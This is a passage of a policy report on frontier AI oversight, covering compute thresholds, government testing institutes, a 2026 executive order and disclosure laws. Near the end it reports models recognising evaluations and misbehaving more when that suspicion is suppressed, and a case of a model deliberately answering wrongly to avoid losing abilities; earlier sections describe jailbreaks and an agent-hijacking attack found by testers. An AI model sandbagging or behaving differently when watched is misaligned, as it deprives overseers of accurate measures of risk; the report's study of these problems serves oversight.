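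### When each duty would apply to a training run

Suppose a company has 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, and the company achieves 40 per cent of this in practice, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. The cluster then performs

30,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 1.19 × 10^19 operations per second,

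or about 1.03 × 10^24 per day. Dividing each threshold by the daily figure gives the time needed to reach it.

| Threshold | When the example run reaches it |
|---|---|
| 10^23 operations (US, biological data) | After about 2 hours and 20 minutes |
| 10^25 operations (EU) | After about 10 days |
| 10^26 operations (US, other models) | After about 97 days |
| 10^20 operations per second at peak (US, clusters) | Never: the peak is about 3 × 10^19 |

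The company's cluster would need about 101,000 of these chips to count as large. A cluster of that size could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. Anyone with a smaller cluster could still pass the model threshold by training for longer, so the duty to report large clusters would not, on its own, have covered this run.

The cluster count also depends on the definition of peak speed. The H100 runs about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, and its advertised speed doubles again with "sparsity", a feature that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Counting both, 30,000 chips have a peak of about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, which exceeds the threshold. BIS's proposal excluded sparsity, which would have put this cluster below the threshold.

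Suppose the company decides on 1 May to start a 100-day run on 1 September. The run passes 10^25 on 10 September and 10^26 on 7 December, three days before it ends. The company knows on 1 May that the model will pass 10^25, so on a natural reading of the European rule its notification is due by 15 May, three and a half months before training starts. If the company maintains that nothing is certain until the run passes 10^25, it can wait until 24 September. Under the American proposal, it would have notified BIS on 15 July, the first quarterly date after the decision, and could have been answering questions by mid-August.

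Quarterly reporting can also delay a company's answers until after training ends. If the company decides on 16 July and starts on 1 August, its first notification is due on 15 October. By then, the run has already used more than three quarters of the 10^26 operations. Even if BIS sends its questions the same day, the answers are not due until 14 November, five days after training ends. Few companies could assemble 30,000 chips in two weeks, but one that already owned them could change its plans that quickly. Requiring companies to report within days of a decision, as the European rule does, prevents this delay.

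A company could also plan a run to stay below the threshold. If it trained for 95 days instead of 100, it would stop at about 9.7 × 10^25 operations, have almost the same model, and owe the US government no report on the run.

From the count of operations and some experience with earlier models, an official could guess roughly how good a model would be in general, but not whether it would help someone make a pathogen or break into a bank. Two companies could each report 1.03 × 10^26 operations even if only one had filtered dangerous biology out of its training data. In the United States, BIS could have learned more before the run, because it reserved the right to ask about other risks to national security and might have asked for forecasts like those OpenAI made for GPT-4. After the run, the reports would have included the results of any tests the company had done.

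### Objections to computing thresholds

Critics often object that the computing power used to train a model is a weak guide to its danger. Omaar (2024) questioned computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank. Executive Order 14110 partly allowed for this problem by setting the threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than for others, evidently because a small model of DNA may be more dangerous than a much larger chatbot. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, argued in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, a weaker model released earlier that year, because the company had shifted its effort to post-training.

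The reply is that the threshold only decides who has to answer questions, not which models are dangerous. A government that wants to hear about a model before it exists cannot select it by its test scores, and computing power is one of the few things a company can measure in advance. Schuett and his colleagues defended it in 2023 as a useful proxy for performance, a modest claim that fits the evidence from GPT-4's loss curve. The European system also allows for errors in both directions, since companies can contest the label and the Commission can designate models that nobody has reported to it. This reply works for a duty to report, but it would be much weaker for a rule that banned or licensed models by size, because a mistake would do more harm than creating unnecessary paperwork.

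Fixed thresholds also become less useful over time. As chips improve and companies buy more of them, ordinary models cross the threshold, and the overseer receives reports about models that are no longer near the frontier. Better training methods also let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing power, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold. If, for illustration, the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, far below the American threshold and barely above the European one.

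The US order told the Secretary of Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly, and the European Commission can change the EU's threshold. But raising a threshold to exempt ordinary models makes it easier for efficient, dangerous ones to fall below it. Adjusting one number cannot solve both problems, so the overseer also needs a way to cover particular models below the threshold. The Commission can designate such models, but only if it finds out about them by other means.

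The burden on companies looks small. BIS estimated that answering its questions would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. Even if one company did all that work at $200 an hour, it would pay $1 million, compared with $144 million for the 100-day run in the example (72 million chip-hours at an assumed $2 each). BIS observed that the companies above its thresholds were all well-resourced technology firms. The burden would be a greater concern if the thresholds stayed fixed while training became cheaper, because smaller firms would then have to report.

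Leaks are a more serious worry. A file listing each leading company's next model, its start date and the location of its data centre would be valuable to a rival or a foreign intelligence service. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it, although companies were to send their first notifications by ordinary email. The law protected the reports from publication, but that does not prevent theft. Collecting less would help. To learn that a large run is coming, a government needs its size, its dates and a contact, but not the weights or the training method. Confidential reports also avoid most of the danger in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, since rivals do not see them.

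A report is also of little use to an office that cannot interpret it. *From Principles to Rules* assumes that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information, and urges governments to build up their capacity quickly. Section 4.2 gave the government information but no power to halt or change a run.

### How much outsiders can work out without reports

Governments would have less need of reports if outsiders could estimate training compute well. There are two main ways to estimate it. One multiplies the number of chips by their speed, their utilisation and the length of the run, as in the example above. The other uses the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or word fragment) in the data. Meta published both numbers for the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024. With 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion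 tokens, the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches Meta's own figure. When a model is this well documented, an outsider hardly needs a report once the model is public.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it withheld every input to both methods of estimating training compute. Epoch AI's widely quoted estimate of about 2 × 10^25 operations relies on unofficial accounts of the model's design. If the estimate is right, training GPT-4 took twice as much compute as the European threshold and a fifth as much as the American one.

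Without such accounts, the uncertainty grows quickly. Suppose an outsider studying the example run can establish only that the company used between 20,000 and 40,000 chips for between 60 and 140 days, at a utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent. Although none of these ranges is very wide, the total could be anything from 3 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^26 operations. The outsider can be confident that the run passed the European threshold but cannot tell whether it passed the American one.

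Governments have nevertheless relied on outside estimates. BIS had already surveyed the companies, but it cited Epoch AI for its statement that virtually no model in use exceeded 10^26, perhaps because it had to keep the companies' answers confidential. The Commission used an Epoch AI estimate for the cost of a run at its own threshold.

Training compute is probably harder to estimate precisely for the models of 2026. Developers now use much more computing power for post-training, where a model may attempt the same problem many times, and the rule of six operations per parameter and token gives a poor estimate of this unless one knows the number of attempts. Companies also use existing models to generate training data for new ones, and whether that work counts towards the new model's total depends on the definition. A leading developer may have several large jobs running in the same data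 centres, so the number of chips it owns is a weaker guide to the compute used for any one model. However, data centres have become so big that outsiders can follow their construction in satellite images, planning files and power contracts. They can often tell that a company has enough chips to pass 10^26 operations within weeks, but not whether it has begun such a training run.

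## Government testers and early access to models, 2023 to 2026

Officials cannot tell from the size of a model's training run whether the model would help someone break into a bank, so they have to test it. Since 2023 the British and American governments have each had an institute for such tests. Neither institute has a legal right to see a model before its release, so both depend on what developers agree to show them.

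### Promises and complaints in 2023 and 2024

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. In November he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where leading developers and a group of governments agreed that governments should take part in testing new models before and after release. The agreement was not binding, and it did not define access or specify how long before a launch it should begin.

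Both institutes were founded that month. Britain named its institute the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) established the American one on President Biden's instructions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) includes the argument that public institutes let researchers look for dangers without the conflicts of interest they would face in the industry.

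The promises produced little at first. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had still not let the British institute test a model before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. Companies also did not want to repeat the process for every country that asked. In May the institute published results for five unnamed models that were already public. Its testers got harmful answers from all five with simple jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

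Access improved that summer. Anthropic gave the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart. The American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, a date that MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* confirms. The agreements promised NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. They did not require anyone to publish the test results, and other frontier developers had not signed such agreements.

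### What testers can be given

"Access" can mean anything from an ordinary customer's account to a copy of the model. The difference matters most when a model refuses requests. Suppose a model could complete 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks but refuses nine requests out of ten. Testers who use it as a customer would see a success rate of 6 per cent, the same as for a much weaker model that never refuses. A criminal with a reliable jailbreak could get the model to complete 60 per cent of the tasks, ten times the rate the testers measured.

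| Kind of access | What a tester can find | What the tester still cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| Public-style interface | How the finished product answers, and which jailbreaks work | Abilities that refusals conceal |
| Version with fewer safeguards | What the model can do for someone who defeats its safeguards | How hard the safeguards are to defeat |
| Visible reasoning | Near misses, shortcuts and signs that the model suspects a test | Anything the model works out without writing it down |
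| Classified facility | How the model performs on secret material, such as unpublished software flaws | Little is hidden from the tester, but outsiders cannot check the results |
| The weights | What further training brings out, and which internal patterns go with a behaviour | Which training data or methods caused the behaviour |

Testers need the version with fewer safeguards to measure how much harm is possible, and the ordinary version to measure how much work an attacker would have to do.

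Visible reasoning is the text that many recent models write before they answer. Developers usually show customers only a summary, partly because a rival could train its own model on the full text. The full text can help a tester understand why a model failed a task. A model that chose the right attack but mistyped one command is much closer to being dangerous than one that never identified a plausible attack, though both score zero.

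Testing in a classified facility protects the secrets of both the government and the developer. If testers send their questions to a company's servers, the company can log them, and questions about real weapons or unpatched flaws in military software are sensitive. Developers guard a model's weights most closely, but the weights do not include a record of how the model was developed. To study that history, testers need material such as checkpoints, source code and training data. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has promised all three to its embedded evaluators.

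### What early testing found

The two institutes published their first joint report in November 2024. It covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released four weeks earlier. Before the release, the institutes had tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, using question sets and longer agent tasks, in which the model used software tools over many steps. It solved 13 of 40 publicly available hacking exercises, one fewer than the best earlier model. American testers also used publicly known jailbreaks to get past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. The institutes cautioned that they had worked with limited time and resources. They did not describe any change Anthropic made as a result.

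In December they published a similar report on OpenAI's o1, which solved 18 of the same 40 exercises, compared with 14 for the best earlier model. The difference is small, and o1's new successes were mostly in cryptography. An official could learn from these reports roughly how a model compared with its predecessors and that known jailbreaks still worked, but neither finding would have surprised the developers much.

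Testing became more thorough in 2025. OpenAI described two cases in a post that September. In one, CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and used it to learn how the system was built. CAISI's staff then attacked the released version, where they found two security flaws and combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent. About half the time, the attack let them take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI's engineers had at first thought that other defences made the flaws harmless, but they fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

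The British institute began work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, about two months before ChatGPT Agent came out and three before GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers prototype safeguards, versions of the models that did not refuse requests, and the reasoning of the automated monitor that watches for dangerous requests. It could also switch off some defences so that the testers could study the others. The testers submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing its software, its enforcement rules and the training of its monitors. Anthropic reported in the same month that it had redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers found a jailbreak, because a patch would not have been enough.

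These accounts come from the companies, which had reason to pick examples that ended well. They still show that access can uncover things the developer does not know, as well as give overseers information it already has. OpenAI did not know about the attack on ChatGPT Agent, so no disclosure law could have made the company report it. The testers learned some of what neither they nor the developer had known. To do so, they relied on months of contact, unusual versions of the product and engineers who answered their questions.

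### CAISI's expansion and loss of influence

In June 2025, after the change of president, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and narrowed its focus to "demonstrable risks", giving hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons as examples. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that its core work was much the same, since it would still test models and make voluntary agreements with companies. CAISI later renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports.

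On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements between CAISI and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that the companies may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and that CAISI may test models after release as well as before. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* adds that the agreements allow tests in classified settings and that CAISI had already carried out more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That number is hard to interpret because CAISI has not said how many of these evaluations came before a release or how long each took. Its job also includes testing foreign models, which requires no permission from the developer once they are public.

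Within weeks, the White House had CAISI take the announcement down. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, also told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order. Some of their colleagues were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group of agencies the work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI argued for strengthening CAISI, since the developers knew its technical staff and the alternative was supervision by security agencies they knew less well.

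CAISI continued to test models, but its findings had little influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its part in the government's decision to impose export controls on Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. CAISI seems to have tested a model days before the model went offline, and its head briefed officials on technical matters. Yet the outcome depended on a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Neither the government nor the companies were legally required to listen to CAISI.

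The British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, by Transformer's count. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts the ratio of budgets at about eight to one. The figures probably differ because Transformer counts half of a $10 million loan in CAISI's yearly funds, on top of the $10 million from Congress. Transformer also notes that the launch documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British testers and none found by CAISI. This is only weak evidence that CAISI found nothing, since it may have reported its findings in confidence.

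### Executive Order 14409

An earlier, stronger draft of President Trump's executive order asked developers to submit models for a 90-day review. LaCasse, citing reports in Politico, writes in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* that Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but rejected it after speaking to David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The administration was split. Sacks favoured a light approach, while Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, preferred that developers voluntarily let the government see models first. The order of 2 June largely followed their plan and cut the period to 30 days.

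Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to, among other things, create a classified benchmark to test how well models can carry out cyberattacks and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency.

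The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is likely to be covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out any reading that would create compulsory licensing or advance approval.

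The 30 days therefore lead up to the model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before its public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and hospitals on 1 October, so that they can repair their software, and to everyone else on 1 November. Government testers could have the model from 1 September, 61 days before the public. If the developer releases it to partners and the public on the same day, testers could have it 30 days before the public. Under the earlier draft, if it counted back from the same event, testing could have started on 3 July.

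Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that hands over its model on 29 September for a release on 1 October has still taken part. The text leaves open how much of the thirty days will go to deciding whether a model is covered, which the NSA can hardly do without testing it. If that testing takes two of the four weeks, only two remain for finding out what else the model can do.

Biden's order required companies to report on their models but did not give the government any models to test. Under Trump's order, the government can get access to the model itself, but at a later stage and only if the developer agrees.

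The administration finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August and arranged to discuss it with companies on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It did not publish the document. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report based on Axios, adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. An official said the government would not necessarily release a document just because it was unclassified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret in September, and that nobody had to publish the results of a review or say which companies had taken part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its GPT-6 Astra model because Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said so. He called the process "productive".

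The order sets no penalty for companies that refuse, but the same government had recently used export controls against Anthropic's models and had delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. Developers that want to avoid a sudden ban therefore have a reason to show officials a model early. The list of participants is secret, so it is impossible to say how far fear of a ban explains their cooperation.

### The dispute over British access

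Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Citing Politico, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep the new models from the British institute until American officials had reviewed them. A senior official said "they're American companies" and described the request as standing policy for every new frontier model.

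Anthropic had already withheld its latest Mythos model from the British institute. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes this to the American request. Bloomberg reported, in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. Both could be true if the company complied with the request and preferred not to discuss it.

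The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had already dropped the policy (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute would again be able to test leading models before release. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked how durable the arrangement was, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

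A request from one White House office was enough to keep the British institute from testing the September models before release, though it was the best-funded government tester in the world and had spent three years building its skills and its relations with developers. A government may reasonably want to see first whether a domestic company has built something that works as a weapon. But the companies launched the models without waiting for the British, so putting the American review first left the institute no time to test them. The institute therefore needs the consent of both the developer and the US government for access, and it cannot compel either.

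CAISI also depends on political favour. In April the White House removed its newly appointed head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and his successor resigned within months. By November the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and had no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would lead the centre to soften its findings to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more influence and money.

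### How much a month of testing can find

A month is plenty of time to run a fixed set of questions but is short for finding rare failures. Suppose an AI agent does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 long tasks. Testers need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, because the chance of missing it every time is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. If each attempt takes eight hours and the testers can run 20 at a time, they need 50 days. If they can run 100 at a time, they need ten, so a tester with a short window may gain more from extra computing power than from a few more days. Someone must also read the records of what the agent did, and CAISI is short of people.

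Testing just before release gives testers little time and comes too late to influence some decisions. The developer can still improve its safeguards, but it chose the training data months ago and will have promised customers a release date. If it keeps adjusting the model until the last day, it may release a different version from the one testers examined.

Delaying a model can also harm the potential victims of hacking. A model that finds flaws for attackers can find the same flaws for defenders, but a hospital cannot use it to repair its systems until somebody provides it. Hindustan Times reports that White House advisers, including Sacks, warned that zealous testing could slow deployment and innovation. This is a good argument against making every launch wait three months, but not against starting tests earlier. The order already lets developers approach the government while a model is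 under development, and testers who had practised on checkpoints could make much better use of the final 30 days.

### Dangers outside the benchmark

The secret benchmark measures only hacking ability. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of offensive cyber ability. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as continuing a shift in focus from the safety of AI systems to security. The framework would give the government no early access to a model that was poor at hacking but gave excellent advice on growing pathogens, because that model would not be "covered".

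CAISI's own agreements partly fill this gap. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a chemistry benchmark that the data company Scale AI developed with the centre and published in October. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on its 600 questions, which cover topics with both harmless and dangerous uses, and the best model answered roughly 67 per cent correctly. Models often recognised that a question could serve a dangerous purpose and answered it anyway. Such results give a government reason to ask for better safeguards, but they do not trigger access under the order.

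There is a reasonable case for starting with hacking, because success is easy to measure (a program either breaks in or does not) and the NSA has unusual expertise. By contrast, testers cannot ethically check advice on pathogens by letting a novice make one. But hacking is not necessarily the worst danger just because it is easier to measure.

### Models that recognise a test

Testers cannot easily learn how a model will behave in real use if it can tell that it is being tested and acts differently. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and conversation transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. Given one example of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human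 comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing.

Recognising a test is a problem only if it changes how a model behaves. Anthropic found signs of such a change when it examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the model's release in September 2025. The model sometimes wrote that it thought someone was testing it. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns that seemed to represent this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

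Such an effect could lead an overseer to underestimate how often a model misbehaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of the tasks it believes are real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 1 per cent of them (5 per cent of the remaining fifth). If it also mistakes a tenth of real tasks for tests, it will misbehave in 4.5 per cent of real tasks, more than four times the rate the testers measured. They cannot correct for this unless they know what share of the tests the model recognised.

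Better access helps, but no single kind is enough. A model's visible reasoning can reveal that it suspects a test, but only when the model writes that suspicion down. Anthropic's experiment needed access to the model's internals, which an outsider would get only with the weights or the developer's help. Testers could also make their tasks more realistic by copying them from records of actual use, but the developer holds those records. Keeping test questions secret, as Scale did, prevents a model from learning the answers in training, but an unfamiliar question can still look like a test.

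A model might deliberately do badly on a hacking benchmark. Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, found in 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately gave wrong answers to arithmetic problems after reading documents indicating that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. The researchers had planted those documents, and there is little public evidence of models doing the same in real tests of dangerous abilities. A good score on the NSA's benchmark is therefore solid evidence that a model can hack, but a bad score is weaker evidence that it cannot, because the model may have held back or the testers may have failed to bring out its full ability.

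### Secrecy and voluntary cooperation

The NSA's director decides which models are covered and also has a leading part in setting the standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no qualified outsider is in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and government contracts, and they take no money from the developers. Officials would still make the final decision. The paper acknowledges that another layer would take time and money but considers this manageable. It also calls for published criteria for choosing trusted partners, since a firm that receives a powerful model early gains an advantage over its competitors.

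Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. If the government published the benchmark, developers could train their models on it, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would lose their meaning. A detailed account of what a model can break into would help criminals. Publishing scores could also speed up the race between developers that Armstrong and colleagues described. None of these reasons applies to the names of participating companies, the dates of the tests or the general rules of the framework. CBS News reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to release the framework, arguing that the public should know how the government interprets the law. CAISI's public reports before June also suggest that a tester can publish useful findings without revealing its methods.

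As with the reports on training runs, confidential information can still be stolen. The Congressional Research Service warns that hackers could target federal systems that hold model details and cyber-threat data.

Voluntary cooperation has worked better than the complaints of 2024 suggest. The most productive tests so far were voluntary, and a statute would probably not have listed the prototypes and partly disabled safeguards that OpenAI gave the British institute access to. A company compelled by law might hand over only what was required and let its engineers say as little as possible. Informal arrangements can also be adjusted as quickly as the models change.

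But that record comes from companies that wanted to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if a major developer declines to take part, and some members of Congress have proposed requiring tests before release. The developer with the most worrying model has the strongest reason to decline, and under the present framework it could do so without the public finding out, because nobody has to disclose who took part.

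## From disclosure proposals to disclosure laws, 2023 to 2026

A legal duty to disclose binds even a developer that declines voluntary tests of a worrying model. Lawmakers must decide what developers have to report, when, and to whom. Researchers proposed answers in 2023 and 2024, and by late 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had adopted disclosure rules.

### Who should receive which facts

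The AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covers harms that AI systems have already caused. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report dangers earlier, including near misses. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, so the proposal may reflect what at least one developer could accept.

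Under the scheme, a company tells only the government how it builds its models and what it plans to build next, which covers current and upcoming training runs, architecture, data, computing power and expected uses. The company shares safety test results, evidence of dangerous abilities, incidents and descriptions of safeguards with the government, other developers, and independent experts who can keep them secure. A developer receives these reports only if it contributes its own.

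Suppose a company's testers discover in March that a checkpoint of an unreleased model can turn a description of a software flaw into a working attack. The scheme's cybersecurity appendix lists this ability among those disclosed to all recipients. The company would send officials the test results, a list of the training datasets, the location of the data centres and a statement of whether it intends the model for offensive hacking. Rivals and experts would get the results and an account of the safeguards, possibly without the company's name.

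Officials could then ask for further tests, and a rival could look for the same ability in its own models. The experts could tell officials whether the test was any good. The finding would matter less, for example, if any competent hacker could have exploited the flaw.

In this example, however, rivals may well guess whose model it is, because only a handful of companies build such models, and Kolt and colleagues admit that the tests themselves can reveal the developer. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, learning that a rival is slightly ahead leads a team to cut its precautions. The company could reduce this danger by sending the test to rivals but the score only to the government. Rivals could still check their own models, but they would not learn how they compare.

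Reciprocity rewards companies for joining, but it also means that a careless developer that stays out gets no warning, even though it may need one most. Officials would have to warn that developer themselves.

The two lists also overlap. In the biology appendix, the results of tests of general scientific skill, such as designing experiments, go only to the government, while the results of tests for dangerous biological abilities go to everyone. A finding that a model designs excellent experiments with viruses could belong on either list. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but do not draw a precise line. They also leave open when a company should report, which matters if it makes a finding months before release.

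Companies' most obvious objection is that a report creates evidence against them. Kolt and colleagues suggest safe harbours, rules that protect a company from legal liability for taking part. In American aviation, NASA has collected confidential safety reports since 1976, and the aviation regulator waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations, except for crimes and accidents. A safe harbour for AI could also be narrow, barring plaintiffs from using the report in court but leaving them free to sue over the harm and prove it with other evidence. A wider one would let a company escape responsibility for a disaster by reporting it first.

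For a voluntary version of the scheme, Kolt and colleagues propose something like a bond. Companies would pay a deposit and get it back in stages as long as they kept reporting in good faith. This addresses companies' fear of being the only one to disclose, since a rival that stopped reporting would lose its deposit.

### Telling the public

In October 2024, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* in TIME. Ball was a policy researcher who had opposed California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. They disagreed about how dangerous AI was likely to become, but both thought the public knew too little about it.

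They proposed that a developer tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, as defined by its own safety plan. They also proposed that developers publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow and their reasons for thinking the models safe, and that the law protect employees who report dangers.

In the hacking example, the public would have heard about the ability in March rather than at the launch in July. Customers, journalists and legislators would have known that the company had crossed its own danger line, and could have pressed it to explain its response. Rivals and thieves would have heard too. A short notice that leaves out the method would give criminals little help, but it could still intensify a race. The proposal trades some of the safety of Kolt and colleagues' confidential reports for more public pressure.

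### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which Ball wrote with Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan and the Carnegie Endowment published in June 2025, argued that the law should target companies rather than models. The law could, for instance, cover every company that spends more than some large sum a year on AI research and development, and require scrutiny of how each one manages risk across all its work.

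They argue that many dangers do not come from a single finished model. A spy may steal a training method, or staff may give an unreleased model too much freedom. They also argue that training compute has become a weaker guide to ability as developers have put more effort into post-training. A company might also train three models with 6 × 10^25 operations each, using 1.8 × 10^26 in total, without any of them reaching a threshold of 10^26. A rule based on the company's spending would still cover the company.

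Such a rule can miss a small team that builds a powerful model cheaply, and it can cover a bank that spends heavily on customer-service chatbots. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the same problem for definitions based on models, where a broad definition burdens fairly harmless systems and a narrow one misses dangerous ones.

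California combined the two approaches. Its law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, but the heaviest duties fall only on companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The statute counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10^26, which partly answers the complaint about post-training.

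A revenue threshold can miss companies that train large models, though. By 2025 Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion and had no product. Such a company would not count as a large developer under California's law, no matter how large a model it trained. A threshold based on research spending could include it.

### What the laws require

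California's legislature passed an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), gave the state the approach that became known as "trust but verify". Newsom signed SB 1047's successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law did not require these audits.

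New York followed with the RAISE Act. The legislature's version would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 only after securing amendments that brought it closer to California's law. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that the amendments became law in March 2026. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. In Dunne's (2026) view, the three states' laws appear coordinated because they share definitions and core duties, though Illinois also requires audits.

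The European Commission published the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is formally voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and others must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

| Rule | What the company provides | Recipient | Stage | Deadline |
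|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Model report: risks, tests, safeguards and why the remaining risk is acceptable | The Commission's AI Office | Release | By the launch, or up to 15 working days later if an interim report comes first |
| EU Code | Serious incident report | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | After an incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework | Public | All stages | In force since 1 January 2026; yearly review |
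| California SB 53 | Transparency report | Public | Release | By the launch |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident report | Office of Emergency Services | After an incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are at imminent risk |
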